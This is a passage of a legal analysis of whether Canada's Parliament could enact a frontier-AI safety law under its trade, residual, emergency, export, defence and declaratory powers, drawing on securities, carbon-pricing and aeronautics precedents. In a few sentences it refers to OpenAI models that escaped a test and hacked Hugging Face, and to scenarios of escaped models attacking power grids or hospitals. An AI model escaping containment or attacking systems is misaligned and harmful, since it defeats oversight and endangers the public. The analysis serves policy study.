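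On the fourth indicator, the provinces could all pass identical AI statutes and even appoint a joint regulator. But none could promise to keep the arrangement, because a legislature cannot prevent its successors from repealing a law. Since this is true of every provincial subject, it counts only where a province's withdrawal would defeat a national goal. Withdrawal from a joint AI scheme might do so, because a developer could move its work to the province that withdrew, and a dangerous model there could attack a power grid anywhere in Canada.

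The fifth indicator mostly follows from the fourth. But a province could object that many leading developers train their models outside Canada, so the scheme would have a large gap even if it included every province. This objection is weak against the duty to test before release, since Parliament can apply that duty to every company that offers a model in Canada. It is stronger against the power to halt training, because a company can train its models in another country.

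Lord reports that some commentators complain that the last two indicators invite judges to ask which government would regulate more efficiently. The Supreme Court has said that this approach is wrong, so federal lawyers could not win by showing that one federal AI regulator would be cheaper or more expert than ten provincial ones.

### The national securities regulator of 2011

Canada has no national regulator for its stock and bond markets, which the provinces regulate. People had proposed a single regulator for more than 50 years before the federal government drafted a statute to create one and asked the Supreme Court whether Parliament could pass it. Ontario supported the plan, while Alberta, Quebec, Manitoba and New Brunswick opposed it.

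In *Reference re Securities Act* (2011), all nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the trade and commerce power did not support a proposed federal securities law. The draft covered all trading in securities, including the registration of dealers, the documents that companies must publish when they sell shares, insider trading and conflicts of interest. Much of it copied provincial law. The federal government argued that capital markets supply money to every industry, and that a once local business had become a national one. The court accepted that these markets were enormously important and largely crossed borders, but it found no evidence that they had changed so completely that the day-to-day supervision of every dealer had become a national matter. It saw no necessary link, for instance, between efficient national markets and the rules for registering a dealer in Saskatchewan.

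The judges found that two parts of the draft seemed to fall within Parliament's power: the control of systemic risk, where one firm's failure sets off others across the financial system, and the collection of data across the country. These parts could not make the rest valid, because the government had asked about a single scheme that had to be upheld or rejected as a whole. The draft also let each province choose whether to join, which undermined the claim that the scheme needed all of them.

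### The narrower law of 2018

The federal government, five provinces and Yukon then designed a cooperative system. The provinces would pass a common statute for the everyday regulation of securities, and Parliament would pass a separate one on systemic risk and financial crime. Quebec challenged the plan, but the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously approved it in *Reference re Pan-Canadian Securities Regulation* (2018).

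The federal draft defined systemic risk as a threat to the stability of Canada's financial system as a whole that was connected with capital markets and could cause material harm to the Canadian economy. Every important regulatory power was tied to that definition. The regulator could designate a financial product as "systemically important" only if the product could pose such a risk, and could then impose requirements only to address the risk. Before designating a product, it had to consider whether provincial rules already dealt with the problem. It could issue urgent orders only against "a serious and immediate systemic risk". Its power to demand records served mainly to monitor the markets and to detect or reduce these risks. The draft did not require dealers to register.

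This time the third indicator favoured the federal government. The court said a law may affect a particular industry if it focuses on matters that affect trade as a whole. The provinces could regulate systemic risk in their own markets, and some did, but any of them could leave a joint scheme and expose the others. The court also accepted a requirement that a council of federal and provincial ministers approve federal regulations. Giving provinces a vote on the detailed rules of a federal AI law would therefore not in itself make the law invalid.

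Daly and Mancini conclude in Administrative Law Matters that neither branch of the trade and commerce power can support national standards that apply everywhere in Canada. This seems too strong. In 2011 the Supreme Court of Canada said that minimum standards to protect the stability of financial markets "might well relate to trade as a whole", and in 2018 it approved a draft law that allowed binding national requirements for that purpose. Their conclusion is more likely to hold for ordinary product standards, such as grades of apples.

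### Moving the sample law towards the second case

The sample law resembles the 2018 draft in purpose, because it deals with extreme dangers and does not regulate most commercial software. Its structure is closer to that of the 2011 draft, because every company above the threshold must register, publish a plan and accept supervision, even if no one has found that its models threaten the country. A drafter could change this by adapting the definition the court has already approved. A "systemic AI risk" might mean a threat to essential services or markets across Canada that originates in or spreads through a frontier model and could materially harm the Canadian economy.

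The regulator would then designate models that could pose such a risk and set testing and safety-plan requirements to address it. The company would no longer face open-ended supervision of how it runs its business. The halt power would be based on the urgent orders in the 2018 draft and would require a serious and immediate systemic risk.

Incident reports need the least change. They resemble the national data collection that the court treated as a federal matter in 2011, provided that reportable incidents relate to systemic risk. The register could be redrafted so that a developer must tell the regulator who it is and what it is training but does not need permission to operate. That would make it less like the registration of securities dealers and the insurance licence of 1916. Administrative fines would also be easier to defend under the general branch than under the criminal law power,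 because a law under the general branch can use civil remedies, as the competition statute did.

The federal government would have one advantage it lacked in 2011, because the provinces do not have a long history of regulating frontier AI. They had regulated securities for decades, so the government had to prove that the business had changed fundamentally. It would still need evidence of the risk from AI, since the court in 2011 demanded facts rather than "mere conjecture". The government had expert reports on systemic financial risk in that case, and it could now call experts to explain how an attack on one widely used AI system spreads to the companies that depend on it.

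The greater difficulty is that the sample law is mainly about physical safety. A federal lawyer would defend it as criminal law by arguing that it prevents mass deaths, but would have to argue under section 91(2) that it protects the economy. Opponents would quote the first argument against the second. California's definition of a catastrophe includes an incident that kills 51 people, which may have no measurable effect on trade. It also includes damage of $1 billion, which is less than a tenth of one percent of what Canada produces in a year.

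A drafter who relied on the trade power would therefore have to set a higher economic threshold, or define the harm as damage to payment systems, power grids and communications. Such a law would cover AI cyberattacks well and biological weapons less naturally, although a pandemic can also shut down an economy. With these changes, the duties on testing and reporting would have a good chance of being upheld. A court could still decide that a law about deadly technology is not a trade law, even though the deaths it aims to prevent would cause economic losses.

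### Privacy and spam

Parliament has already used the general branch to regulate digital businesses, and its privacy statute shows that federal drafters have been cautious. The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act of 2000 (PIPEDA) was the first national privacy law for Canada's private sector. Scassa explains that it covered only information that organisations collect, use or disclose in the course of "commercial activity", because Parliament had to rely on the general trade power. A charity that keeps a list of its donors is usually outside the statute, but selling the list is a commercial activity.

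Despite this limit, Quebec's government announced in December 2003 that it would ask the Quebec Court of Appeal whether PIPEDA was constitutional, but it later abandoned the case. An insurance company raised the issue again in 2010, and the Federal Court decided the dispute without settling the constitutional question. PIPEDA is therefore weak authority for the sample law. It has operated for more than two decades, partly because it exempts provinces that have similar laws of their own, but these cases do not establish that its commercial limit is necessary or sufficient.

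A court did rule on the anti-spam law, which forbids companies from sending commercial electronic messages without the recipient's consent, subject to exceptions. The law applies even when the sender and recipient are in the same province. A Quebec training company, fined for its promotional emails, argued that Parliament had no power to pass it. In 2020, the Federal Court of Appeal upheld the law as a valid exercise of the general trade and commerce power, as Scassa notes.

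The anti-spam law fits the five indicators well. A federal agency enforces it against senders in every industry, and a province without such a law could become a base for sending spam to the rest of the country. The ruling helps the sample law on the last point, because a model released on the internet spreads as easily as an email. It helps less on the third indicator, because any business can send spam but only a handful of companies develop frontier models. The anti-spam law also regulates messages that are commercial by definition, while several of the sample law's duties apply before a developer offers a product or service.

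### Developers with nothing to sell

Limiting the sample law to commercial activity, as PIPEDA does, would make it easier to defend in court but could exempt some dangerous models. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act faced this problem because it would have regulated design and development, much of which happens inside an organisation. In Scassa's reading, the Act's coverage would have depended on whether the organisation was run for profit and had customers in Canada outside its home province or country.

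Under that approach, a non-profit laboratory could train a frontier model without being covered. A better rule would depend on what the laboratory does. If it sells access to its model, it is trading, even if it spends the income on research. If it sells nothing, the cross-border branch gives Parliament little support, and the general branch becomes the better basis because it does not require every regulated act to be a sale, as long as the law as a whole protects the national economy. Federal lawyers could argue that a model is no less dangerous to the banking system because a non-profit trained it. Provincial lawyers would reply that a law covering people who do not trade must really be about safety. Each non-commercial developer that Parliament adds would strengthen their argument that the law's pith and substance is not trade.

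Universities are harder to cover under this power because education is a provincial subject and publishing research is not ordinarily commerce. A university is easier to cover if it licenses its model to a company or trains one under contract. A drafter could exempt academic research until the university supplies the model to someone else. Few universities can afford a frontier-scale training run, so the exemption would exclude little for now, but it would matter more if training became cheaper.

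A company that keeps its model to itself may still profit from it, for instance by using it to write software or design the next model. This is economic activity, but no product crosses a border. Under the cross-border branch, Parliament could perhaps require safety tests during development in order to control the later sale, as it controlled local oil sales to make its import policy work. That argument fails if the company never plans to sell the model. The general branch is more promising, because the danger to other businesses does not depend on a sale. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test, so the sample law would not have applied to them before the hack if it began only at release.

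Some developers also give away a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with suitable computers needs to run it. A company may do this to attract customers to its paid services or to undercut a rival, and a court could easily treat such a release as commercial. A hobbyist or a research group may have no business purpose at all. Either way, copies spread across the country within hours, and an order to withdraw the model cannot retrieve them. One province that allowed the release of a dangerous model would expose all the others, which makes this the strongest case under the fifth indicator. It is also a reason to require testing before the release, since the regulator can do little afterwards. (Export controls, which can restrict sending weights abroad, rest on the federal power over international trade.)

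Parliament could divide the statute so that it does not rest on a single power. One part would regulate commercial developers under section 91(2). Another would use the criminal law power to prohibit anyone, including a university or a hobbyist, from releasing a model with specified dangerous abilities. The 2018 securities draft had separate parts for criminal offences, and nobody disputed Parliament's power to enact those. However, a non-profit laboratory outside the commercial part would not have to register or report incidents, so the regulator might not learn of its model until after the weights were public.

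## Canada's power over national concerns and emergencies

Neither the criminal law power nor the trade power clearly supports the whole sample law, because a criminal statute needs prohibitions and a trade statute may not cover a non-profit laboratory. Parliament would avoid both limits if the law came under its power to legislate for the "peace, order and good government" of Canada. Lawyers call this the residual power because it covers only matters outside the constitution's lists, and the provincial list ends with all matters of a "merely local or private Nature".

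### The three branches

According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies at the University of Alberta, courts today recognise three branches of the residual power, which cover gaps in the lists, matters of national concern, and emergencies.

The gap branch applies where the constitution's drafting is incomplete. For example, the constitution lets provinces incorporate companies "with provincial objects" but does not mention other companies, so Parliament incorporates those. A frontier AI law does not fill a gap of this kind. The constitution does not mention AI, but a subject it does not mention can still fall under an existing power, as the sale of refrigerators falls under the provinces' power over property and civil rights.

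The national concern branch gives Parliament permanent power over a subject, while the emergency branch gives it temporary power over provincial subjects. Monahan and Shaw, in *The National Concern Branch*, explain that in the 1920s the Privy Council, under Lord Haldane, confined the residual power to exceptional crises such as war. In 1946, in a case about a federal temperance law, the Privy Council rejected that view. It held that Parliament could also legislate on a subject that went beyond provincial interests and was by its nature "the concern of the Dominion as a whole". It gave aeronautics as an example.

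The 1946 wording was too broad, because almost any serious problem concerns the whole country. The Supreme Court later had to find a narrower test to keep the residual power from taking over many of the provinces' listed powers.

### Wood waste in Beaver Cove

In 1980 the logging company Crown Zellerbach dredged wood waste from the seabed at Beaver Cove, off Vancouver Island, and dumped it in deeper water nearby. A federal statute forbade dumping at sea without a permit. The company conceded that Parliament could protect fisheries and control waters outside the provinces, according to Quimbee's *R. v. Crown Zellerbach*. But it had dumped the waste inside British Columbia, with no harmful effect on navigation or marine life. Two courts in the province held that Parliament could not forbid this dumping.

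In 1988 the Supreme Court reversed the lower courts by four votes to three. Justice Gerald Le Dain held that marine pollution was a matter of national concern. According to a summary in Ecolex, an environmental law database, a local subject can become a national one only if it has "a singleness, distinctiveness and indivisibility" that separates it from provincial subjects. That means it must be one identifiable problem rather than a label for many, and governments must be unable to deal with it properly in pieces.

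Le Dain thought pollution of the sea met this standard because salt water differs from fresh water in its composition and in how it carries waste, and because the boundary between provincial waters and the federal territorial sea is not visible. He also considered how one province's failure to act would affect people elsewhere, an inquiry later courts call the provincial inability test.

Justice La Forest dissented, objecting that the statute banned dumping any substance, harmful or not. He argued that because nearly everything people do causes pollution, a federal power over it could take away much of the provinces' control of industry. Nine years later he wrote the *Hydro-Québec* majority, which upheld the toxic chemicals law as criminal law rather than as a matter of national concern. This left the provinces free to regulate pollution under their own powers.

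### The carbon pricing test

The Supreme Court of Canada set out the current version of the test in *References re Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act* (2021). The Act put a charge on fuels and a price on the emissions of large industrial plants, but only in provinces whose own carbon pricing was too weak. Saskatchewan, Ontario and Alberta challenged it. The appeal courts of Saskatchewan and Ontario upheld the Act and Alberta's rejected it, all in split decisions. The Supreme Court upheld it six to three.

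Chief Justice Richard Wagner, writing for the majority, defined the matter of the law narrowly, as minimum national standards for how strictly provinces price greenhouse gas emissions. He then applied three steps, and the federal government had to supply evidence at each one.

The government must first show that the matter is of sufficient concern to Canada as a whole. This is a common-sense test, and importance alone does not give Parliament power. Carbon pricing met the test because international expert bodies broadly agreed that it was critical to reducing emissions, and because climate change is, in the majority's words, "an existential threat to human life".

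The government then has to prove that the matter is single, distinct and indivisible. The matter must differ in kind from provincial matters, and a problem does not become different in kind just by spreading across the country. Judges consider whether the matter's nature or effects are mainly international or interprovincial, and whether the federal law would merely duplicate what provinces do. Greenhouse gases qualified because they are a precisely identifiable pollutant that spreads through the whole atmosphere.

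At this second step, the government must also prove provincial inability. It must satisfy the last two General Motors indicators, which concern what the provinces cannot enact and the effect of leaving a province out, and show that a province's failure to act would have grave consequences outside that province. Extra cost or inefficiency does not count, but a serious risk of future harm to life, health or the environment does. The majority reasoned that a province could leave any joint carbon scheme, that polluting businesses might then move there, and that the damage would reach the Arctic, the coasts and Indigenous peoples.

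Finally, the court weighs the intrusion on the provinces against the harm of leaving Parliament unable to act. The Act made companies pay for emissions without telling them how to run their plants. A province could avoid the federal price by setting a strict enough price of its own, as Alberta did for industry. Wagner insisted on "great caution" at every stage, because Parliament's power over a matter of national concern is permanent.

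Justice Russell Brown, dissenting, thought the Act's design refuted the federal case. Because the federal price applied only where a province had not acted, he reasoned that the provinces must have the power to act and that the matter therefore fell within their jurisdiction. He regarded national emissions as the sum of provincial emissions, which each province could control at the source. He also warned that Parliament could legislate in any provincial field by attaching the words "minimum national standards" to it.

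Justice Malcolm Rowe, who agreed with Brown, described the residual power as a last resort for matters that fit nowhere else. In his view, a province that chooses a different policy is exercising its power, and that choice doesn't show that it is unable to act. Justice Suzanne Côté accepted the majority's test but not the Act, because cabinet could rewrite parts of it by regulation.

*Supreme Court of Canada Re-writes the National Concern Test* (Bankes, Leach and Olszynski, 2021) states the main criticism of the ruling in its title. The majority added explicit balancing at the last step, which Brown thought diluted the 1988 test, but it also made the test harder to meet by requiring grave harm outside the province. The federal government cut the fuel charge for consumers to zero in April 2025 for political reasons, but the test remains in force.

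### Is artificial intelligence a national concern?

In 2023, researchers at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute recommended national concern as one of two better foundations for the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Alex Macfarlane, a law student on the team, told Canadian Lawyer that AI is so pervasive and grows so fast that regulating it properly concerns the "nation as a whole". His colleague Isaac Gazendam added that borders cannot contain AI.

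Their argument easily satisfies the first step but supports the second much less. AI is used in hiring, medicine, schools and policing, most of which the provinces regulate, and the more widely it is used, the less it looks like one distinct matter. Its rapid growth does not help either, because the 2021 majority refused to treat the growth of a problem as a difference in kind. The argument that AI crosses borders is stronger, although films and accounting software cross them too.

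Benoît Pelletier, a law professor and former Quebec minister, took the opposite position in Policy Options in September 2023. He argued that AI is "an aggregate of both provincial and federal matters", not a new matter for the residual power. He wrote that AI lacks the singleness required of a national concern, and that it is difficult to see how the federal government could show provincial inability. He preferred that both levels of government regulate AI under their existing powers.

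In 2021 the majority held that a national concern need not be historically new, so whether AI is new now matters little. The argument about aggregates is stronger, and it has good support in a 1976 decision in which five of the nine Supreme Court judges refused to treat inflation as a national concern. Justice Jean Beetz explained that inflation is an aggregate of several subjects, many of them provincial. A Parliament with permanent power over "inflation" could regulate wages, rents and prices in every town. A permanent power over "artificial intelligence" would be similarly broad and would grow as people found new uses for the technology, so Pelletier is right about a matter defined that way.

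### Narrowing the matter to catastrophic risk

The sample law, however, regulates only part of AI. A federal lawyer would describe its matter as the prevention of mass harm by frontier models. That description covers a handful of companies and excludes software for hiring staff or marking essays, so most of Pelletier's provincial matters fall outside it.

Provincial lawyers could answer that "catastrophic risk" is still an aggregate, though a smaller one, because it combines help with biological weapons, attacks on computer networks and the loss of human control over a model. Governments normally handle disease, network security and product safety through different laws. Greenhouse gases are also several substances from many sources, but scientists can express the warming each causes on a common scale, and no comparable scale exists for the dangers of AI models.

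The federal reply is that all these dangers can come from one model. Its abilities arise from the same training, its developer tests and guards it as a whole, and anyone who steals it gets all of them. One government cannot sensibly regulate the model's abilities in biology while another regulates its abilities in hacking. This is a reasonable argument for indivisibility, and probably the best available, but it works only if the statute is limited to powerful general models. If Parliament added specialised laboratory software because it too could help make a weapon, the dangers would no longer come from a single source.

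A narrow description of the matter would have to fit the law's clauses, because judges would check. A clause requiring safety plans to deal with mass casualties would fit, but not if the plans also had to cover biased answers, copyright and misleading advertising. The majority allows the description to include the law's method where the method is central, so federal lawyers might propose "minimum national standards for testing frontier models". But this wording invites Brown's objection that Parliament can set national standards for anything within its powers, so it is safer to stress the danger.

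### Could the provinces deal with it?

To show provincial inability, the federal government would argue, as it would under the trade power, that no province can bind the others to a joint scheme. The 2021 majority accepted this argument for carbon prices, and a court would probably accept it for a minimum standard of AI testing. A lack of provincial experts or slow action by the provinces would not establish inability. Osler's *Finding the balance* (2026), a law firm's article from March, notes that Canada has no comprehensive framework for AI and relies on general laws and rules for particular sectors, but this shows inaction by both levels of government, not provincial inability.

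The case for federal power is in one respect stronger for AI than for carbon emissions, because one missing province could do more to jeopardise a national scheme. Emissions accumulate, so a province that stays out weakens the national effort by its share, whereas a single dangerous model trained in a province without rules can cause a catastrophe on its own.

The evidence is weaker for AI than for greenhouse gases. Every province emits greenhouse gases in measured amounts, but many leading AI developers train their models outside Canada. As under the trade power, this weakens the case for duties on training more than the case for testing before release. To strengthen the case for duties on training, the government would need evidence that companies train frontier models in Canada or would move there to escape regulation elsewhere.

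The government would also have to prove grave consequences outside the province. The hack of Hugging Face shows that models can do damage far from where they run, but not that the damage will be grave. To prove that, the government would need test results on weapons and cyberattacks. Under the criminal law power, three judges were willing to let Parliament act on risks of an unknown degree, but national concern requires at least a serious risk, which the government must prove.

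### The effect on the provinces

The sample law intrudes on fewer people than the carbon price, since almost everyone buys fuel but very few companies train frontier models. But its method is more intrusive, because it tells businesses how to operate, which the majority said the carbon price did not do. Requiring testing and incident reports is a modest intrusion. An order to halt training is a severe one, and a court would weigh it against the deaths it might prevent.

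A drafter could reduce the conflict by copying the carbon statute's design. The federal duties would apply only in provinces without equally strict rules, so Quebec could run its own register and testing scheme. This design suits annual plans and reports better than urgent halt orders, because a dispute over which regulator is in charge could delay an order by days.

The advantage of national concern over the trade power is that the law would cover a non-profit laboratory or a university whose model endangered people in other provinces, whether or not it sold anything. Mondaq's *The demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, a law firm's commentary, infers from the Supreme Court's 2023 impact assessment ruling that the federal government has no jurisdiction over a professor's basic AI research. That is probably right about ordinary research, which threatens nobody in another province,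 but it does not follow that a university could train a model capable of mass harm without federal oversight.

Federal lawyers would plead national concern as an alternative to their other arguments. This residual power covers matters outside the listed powers, so a law that is valid as criminal law or trade regulation does not need it. Judges might also prefer a listed power because they could then uphold the statute without permanently giving Parliament a new subject to legislate on.

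### A frontier that keeps moving

Macfarlane told Canadian Lawyer that the national concern power would give Parliament room to respond to AI "as it's changing". A court may see that flexibility as a problem, because a matter of national concern needs stable boundaries and "frontier" has none. A fixed computation threshold covers different models as training methods improve and computers become cheaper. If ordinary business software exceeded the threshold in ten years, the law would reach most of the economy and Pelletier's objection would again apply in full.

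Defining the frontier by rank, for instance as the world's ten most capable models, has a different defect, which is that rank does not measure danger. An older model would leave the list when better ones appeared, even if it were as dangerous as before, and the list would still contain ten models if every available model were harmless.

The carbon ruling suggests a solution. The carbon pricing Act let cabinet change the list of fuels, add gases and redefine which plants were covered. Alberta's Court of Appeal had feared that cabinet could add any substance. Wagner answered that the Act's purpose limited each of these powers. Cabinet could not list a fuel that emits no greenhouse gas when burned, or assign a gas a global warming potential that science did not support, and a court could strike down a regulation that did so.

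Parliament could limit the AI regulator in the same way. Its statute would define the danger, such as a serious increase in someone's ability to cause mass deaths across provincial borders, and let cabinet add or remove models only on evidence about that danger. The definition of a frontier model could then change while the matter of the law stayed the same. The statute could also leave out any clause that lets regulations override the Act itself. Côté objected most strongly to such clauses in her dissent, and an AI statute does not need one.

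There is a fair argument for upholding the sample law under the national concern branch, given its fixed definition of the danger and duties limited to that danger. The weakest part of the argument is the evidence that one province's inaction would endanger other provinces. A statute on AI in general would probably fail at the second step of the test.

### Aeronautics and nuclear energy

Courts have accepted new technologies as national concerns before. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down an airfield ban that a municipality near Winnipeg had imposed under provincial law. The airfield was small and entirely local, but the court held that aeronautics was a national matter. Aircraft need places to land, and a national system of aviation cannot work if each municipality decides whether to allow airfields.

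Recognition of this kind can exclude provincial rules that have little to do with flying. A company called Opsis ran an emergency call centre at Montreal's main airport without the licence required by Quebec's private security law. Mondaq's *Supreme Court interjurisdictional immunity remains essential constitutional doctrine* reports that in 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously refused to apply the licensing requirement to Opsis because the law impaired the core of the federal power over aeronautics. If frontier AI safety became a national concern, a developer might use the same doctrine, called interjurisdictional immunity, to resist provincial licensing of the people who guard or test its models. The provinces therefore have reason to oppose treating AI safety as a national concern, even if they like the sample law.

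Aeronautics is a poor model for AI as a whole. An aircraft is easy to recognise, and flying is separate from the passengers' business. AI is often part of the business that uses it, as when a bank uses a lending model to make loans.

Nuclear energy is a closer comparison for frontier models. Few organisations can produce it, it has peaceful and military uses, and an accident can harm people in other provinces. In 1993 all seven judges who heard a case about Ontario's nuclear power stations accepted that nuclear energy was a national concern. They split four to three over whether federal power extended to labour relations at the stations. The majority thought it did, partly because the people who run a reactor are essential to its safety. (Parliament had also declared nuclear facilities to be works for the general advantage of Canada, which gives it power over them on a separate basis.)

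The provinces still regulate X-ray machines in hospitals and dental clinics, although these also produce dangerous radiation. AI law could draw a similar line, with Parliament controlling models that could cause a catastrophe and the provinces controlling how a clinic uses AI. But nuclear regulators can count and weigh uranium, while a model is a file that anyone can copy. Canada also passed its first nuclear statute in 1946, after the world had seen what an atomic bomb does. The comparison supports the claim that Parliament may control an extremely dangerous technology, but the evidence that frontier AI is one would have to come from elsewhere.

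### Emergencies and the wage controls of 1975

The emergency branch requires less proof than the national concern branch, but the power it gives Parliament is temporary. In 1975, during high inflation and unemployment, Parliament passed the Anti-Inflation Act, which limited wages, prices, profits and dividends, most of them provincial subjects. The Supreme Court would not recognise inflation as a national concern, but in 1976 it upheld the Act as an emergency measure by seven votes to two. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Anti-Inflation Act Reference* notes that Justice Beetz described the emergency power as concurrent and paramount, so federal law temporarily prevails on subjects that normally belong to the provinces.

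The case extended the meaning of an emergency beyond "war, famine and pestilence", as Lyon pointed out in *The Anti-Inflation Act Reference*, published in the Ottawa Law Review in the 1970s. An actual or imminent attack by an AI model on the power grid or payment systems would clearly be serious enough to count as an emergency.

The judges required little evidence of a crisis. Chief Justice Bora Laskin looked for a "rational basis" for Parliament's belief that there was one. Buglass, writing in the same journal in the 1970s, explains that Laskin consulted outside material to learn what Parliament thought and to test whether its belief was rational. Justice Ronald Ritchie used only the finance minister's White Paper, and only to interpret the preamble, which referred to a "serious national concern" rather than an emergency. Ritchie would have required very clear evidence from the challengers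 that no emergency had arisen. They had filed a study by the economist Richard Lipsey disputing that there was a crisis, but disagreement among experts was not enough.

Beetz, in dissent, thought Parliament should have to declare an emergency unmistakably before it set aside the division of powers. The majority did not require this, but drafters of an emergency AI law would be wise to include such a declaration. His caution is understandable, since judicial deference to claims of emergency has had ugly results. In 1946, after the war had ended, the Privy Council upheld cabinet orders for deporting thousands of Japanese Canadians. The Charter would now give people in that position another defence.

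An emergency law has to be temporary, but the Constitution sets no maximum period. The Anti-Inflation Act was due to expire at the end of 1978, after about three years. In 1923 the Privy Council upheld wartime controls on newsprint that had continued after the fighting stopped, because it left the government to judge when the crisis was over. If a model escaped and caused serious damage, Parliament could probably ban very large training runs for a year or two while it prepared a permanent law. A general fear of future AI would be harder to treat as an emergency, because it has no foreseeable end.

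### Shutting down a model under the Emergencies Act

The federal government already has a statute for sudden crises, the Emergencies Act of 1988. It defines a national emergency as an urgent, critical and temporary situation that the government cannot deal with effectively under any other Canadian law. The situation must also either seriously endanger the lives, health or safety of Canadians and exceed a province's capacity or authority, or seriously threaten the government's ability to preserve Canada's sovereignty, security and territorial integrity.

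Cabinet then has to choose a type of emergency. An escaped model that disabled hospitals might count as an "accident", one of the causes of a public welfare emergency. Cabinet could then requisition property, including a data centre, and control its use. If people were using the model for sabotage, cabinet might declare a public order emergency, which lets it prohibit the use of specified property. It would need reasonable grounds to believe the emergency existed, and would have to consult the provinces. If the effects were confined to one province, cabinet could act only after that province's government had said it could not cope.

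A public welfare declaration lasts 90 days and a public order declaration lasts 30, unless the government renews them. The government must put its reasons before Parliament within seven sitting days, and either house can end the emergency. Anyone who suffers loss from an emergency order, which could include an AI company, is entitled to reasonable compensation.

The government first used the Act in February 2022, against truckers and other protesters who had occupied central Ottawa and blocked border crossings. In 2024 the Federal Court held that the emergency declaration was unreasonable, mainly because police and the provinces could deal with most of the situation under ordinary law. By the same reasoning, the government could more easily claim today that no other law is adequate to deal with a dangerous AI model, because no Canadian statute lets an official shut one down. If Parliament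 enacted the sample law's halt power, officials would normally have to use that power instead of the Act.

The Act could probably support a shutdown order if there were convincing evidence of an imminent attack. Officials would need to identify the model and the computers running it, and show why neither its developer nor a province could stop it in time. A high score on a test of dangerous abilities would rarely be enough if the developer still controlled the model. The order would have little effect on copies outside Canada.

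Permanent licensing could not rest on the emergency branch, even if Parliament renewed it every year. Companies would be registering and filing safety plans in ordinary times, and a court would eventually conclude that the law was regulating an ongoing subject rather than responding to a temporary crisis. A permanent statute can contain powers that apply only in an emergency, as the Emergencies Act does, so the halt power could be valid under this branch if it applied only during a declared emergency. Parliament would need to base the other duties on its powers over criminal law, trade or matters of national concern.

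## Treaties, exports, defence, data centres and spending in Canada

Parliament also has narrower powers that apply to some frontier AI activities, such as when chips cross the border or when federal money pays for research. Foreign trade and defence are undisputed federal subjects, so using these powers is easier to justify than claiming a new matter of national concern. But each power covers only part of what a developer does.

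### Export permits and imported chips

The Export and Import Permits Act, which rests on the power over international trade, lets cabinet list goods and technology that nobody may send abroad without a permit. Disclosing listed technology from Canada to someone abroad counts as a transfer, so the Act can apply to files as well as physical goods. In 2024 cabinet added quantum computers and some advanced semiconductors to the list. It could also list the weights of models with specified dangerous abilities, and the minister could then ask for test results before granting a permit. Export control could therefore support the sample law's testing and reporting duties, with criminal penalties, for any developer that sends models out of Canada, whether a company or a non-profit laboratory.

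An export ban can also work like an order to withdraw a model. In June 2026 a US ban forced Anthropic to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, took the suspension as a warning about relying on a few powerful models. A Canadian ban would have the same effect only on a developer in Canada that could not cut off its foreign customers while still serving its Canadian ones.

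Import controls are better suited to registration. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada acknowledges in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that nearly all the specialised chips used to train AI come from abroad. If large shipments needed a permit, the government would learn who in Canada could train a frontier model. The margarine case of 1949 supports this approach, because the Supreme Court upheld the part of the statute that banned imports. However, if the permit controlled how the buyer carried out every later training run, a province could object that Parliament was using the border to regulate a local business.

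### Defence and national security

Section 91(7) gives Parliament power over the armed forces and defence. Canadian courts have rarely had to define its limits, because governments defended their wartime controls mainly under the emergency branch of the residual power. "National security" is not a head of power, so federal lawyers have to tie a security measure to defence, criminal law or the residual power.

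The Defence Production Act already has a register similar to the sample law's. Anyone in Canada who possesses or transfers certain military goods and technology must register with the federal government, keep a written security plan and report security breaches. Parliament could extend the scheme to models designed for weapons or military cyber operations. It could also require developers of other frontier models to protect the weights from foreign spies, if it had evidence that an enemy could use those models.

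Parliament would have difficulty basing the whole sample law on its defence power, because most people use frontier models for civilian work such as writing software. An army also needs steel and fuel, but that does not let Parliament run every steel mill in peacetime. The defence power best supports registration, security plans and breach reports for models with a demonstrated military use.

### Telecommunications

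Parliament regulates telephone and internet networks because the constitution gives it control over telegraphs and other "works and undertakings" that connect provinces. This power would help most with foreign models. If a foreign developer ignored an order to withdraw a model, a federal law could require Canadian internet providers to block access to it. Users could evade the block with software that hides their location, and copies they had already downloaded would still work. Blocking would also have to comply with the Charter's protection of free expression.

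Sending its product over the internet does not make an AI developer a telecommunications company. In Fastfrate (2009), the Supreme Court held that provincial labour law applied to the Calgary branch of a freight company, which collected goods and hired other firms to carry them to other provinces, because the company did not itself carry the goods across provincial borders. An AI company that sends answers over another firm's network is in much the same position, so Parliament cannot use the federal power over telecommunications to require safety plans or tests before release.

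### Declaring data centres to be federal works

Section 92(10)(c) lets Parliament take control of a local work by declaring it to be "for the general Advantage of Canada". Parliament does not need the province's consent, and courts generally let Parliament decide whether a work qualifies. Parliament has made hundreds of these declarations, most of them for local railways and others for grain elevators and nuclear plants.

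A "work" is a physical thing, so Parliament could declare a data centre but not a model or a company. It need not name each building. In 1971 the Supreme Court accepted a declaration covering feed mills as a class, so an AI statute could define the class by computing capacity. Suppose a centre has 100,000 chips, each of which sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second. It would reach California's threshold for a frontier model in

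10^26 ÷ (10^5 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 29 days. Parliament might declare every centre that could do this within 90 days.

A declaration would support more of the sample law than any other narrow power. Parliament could make operators register, identify customers who rent very large amounts of capacity, and report serious incidents. It could also forbid them to start a large training run until the customer had filed a safety plan, and require them to stop the run if the regulator ordered it. These rules would cover universities and non-profit laboratories too, because the power depends on the building and not on the customer's business.

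But a declaration would not cover models trained abroad, and a developer might avoid it by splitting a training run among several smaller centres. Running a finished model also takes far less computation than training it, so withdrawing a model from use would often involve computers outside the declared class.

Most of a large data centre's work, such as storing hospital records or running payroll software, may have nothing to do with frontier AI. Provinces would object if Parliament tried to control all of it, as a declaration could allow. The declaration over Ontario's nuclear plants extended even to labour relations. A drafter could avoid most of this dispute by applying the federal rules only to large training runs.

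A new declaration might still meet strong political opposition. The Charlottetown Accord, a package of constitutional amendments that voters rejected in 1992, would have required a province's consent to any new declaration. Data centres were already facing local opposition when the federal government published a plan for them in September 2026, according to Global News' *Ottawa lays out plan for AI data centres as community backlash grows*. Residents worried about noise, electricity and water, which provinces and municipalities mostly handle. Even a province that wanted to attract data centres might fear losing control of these matters.

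### Spending and procurement

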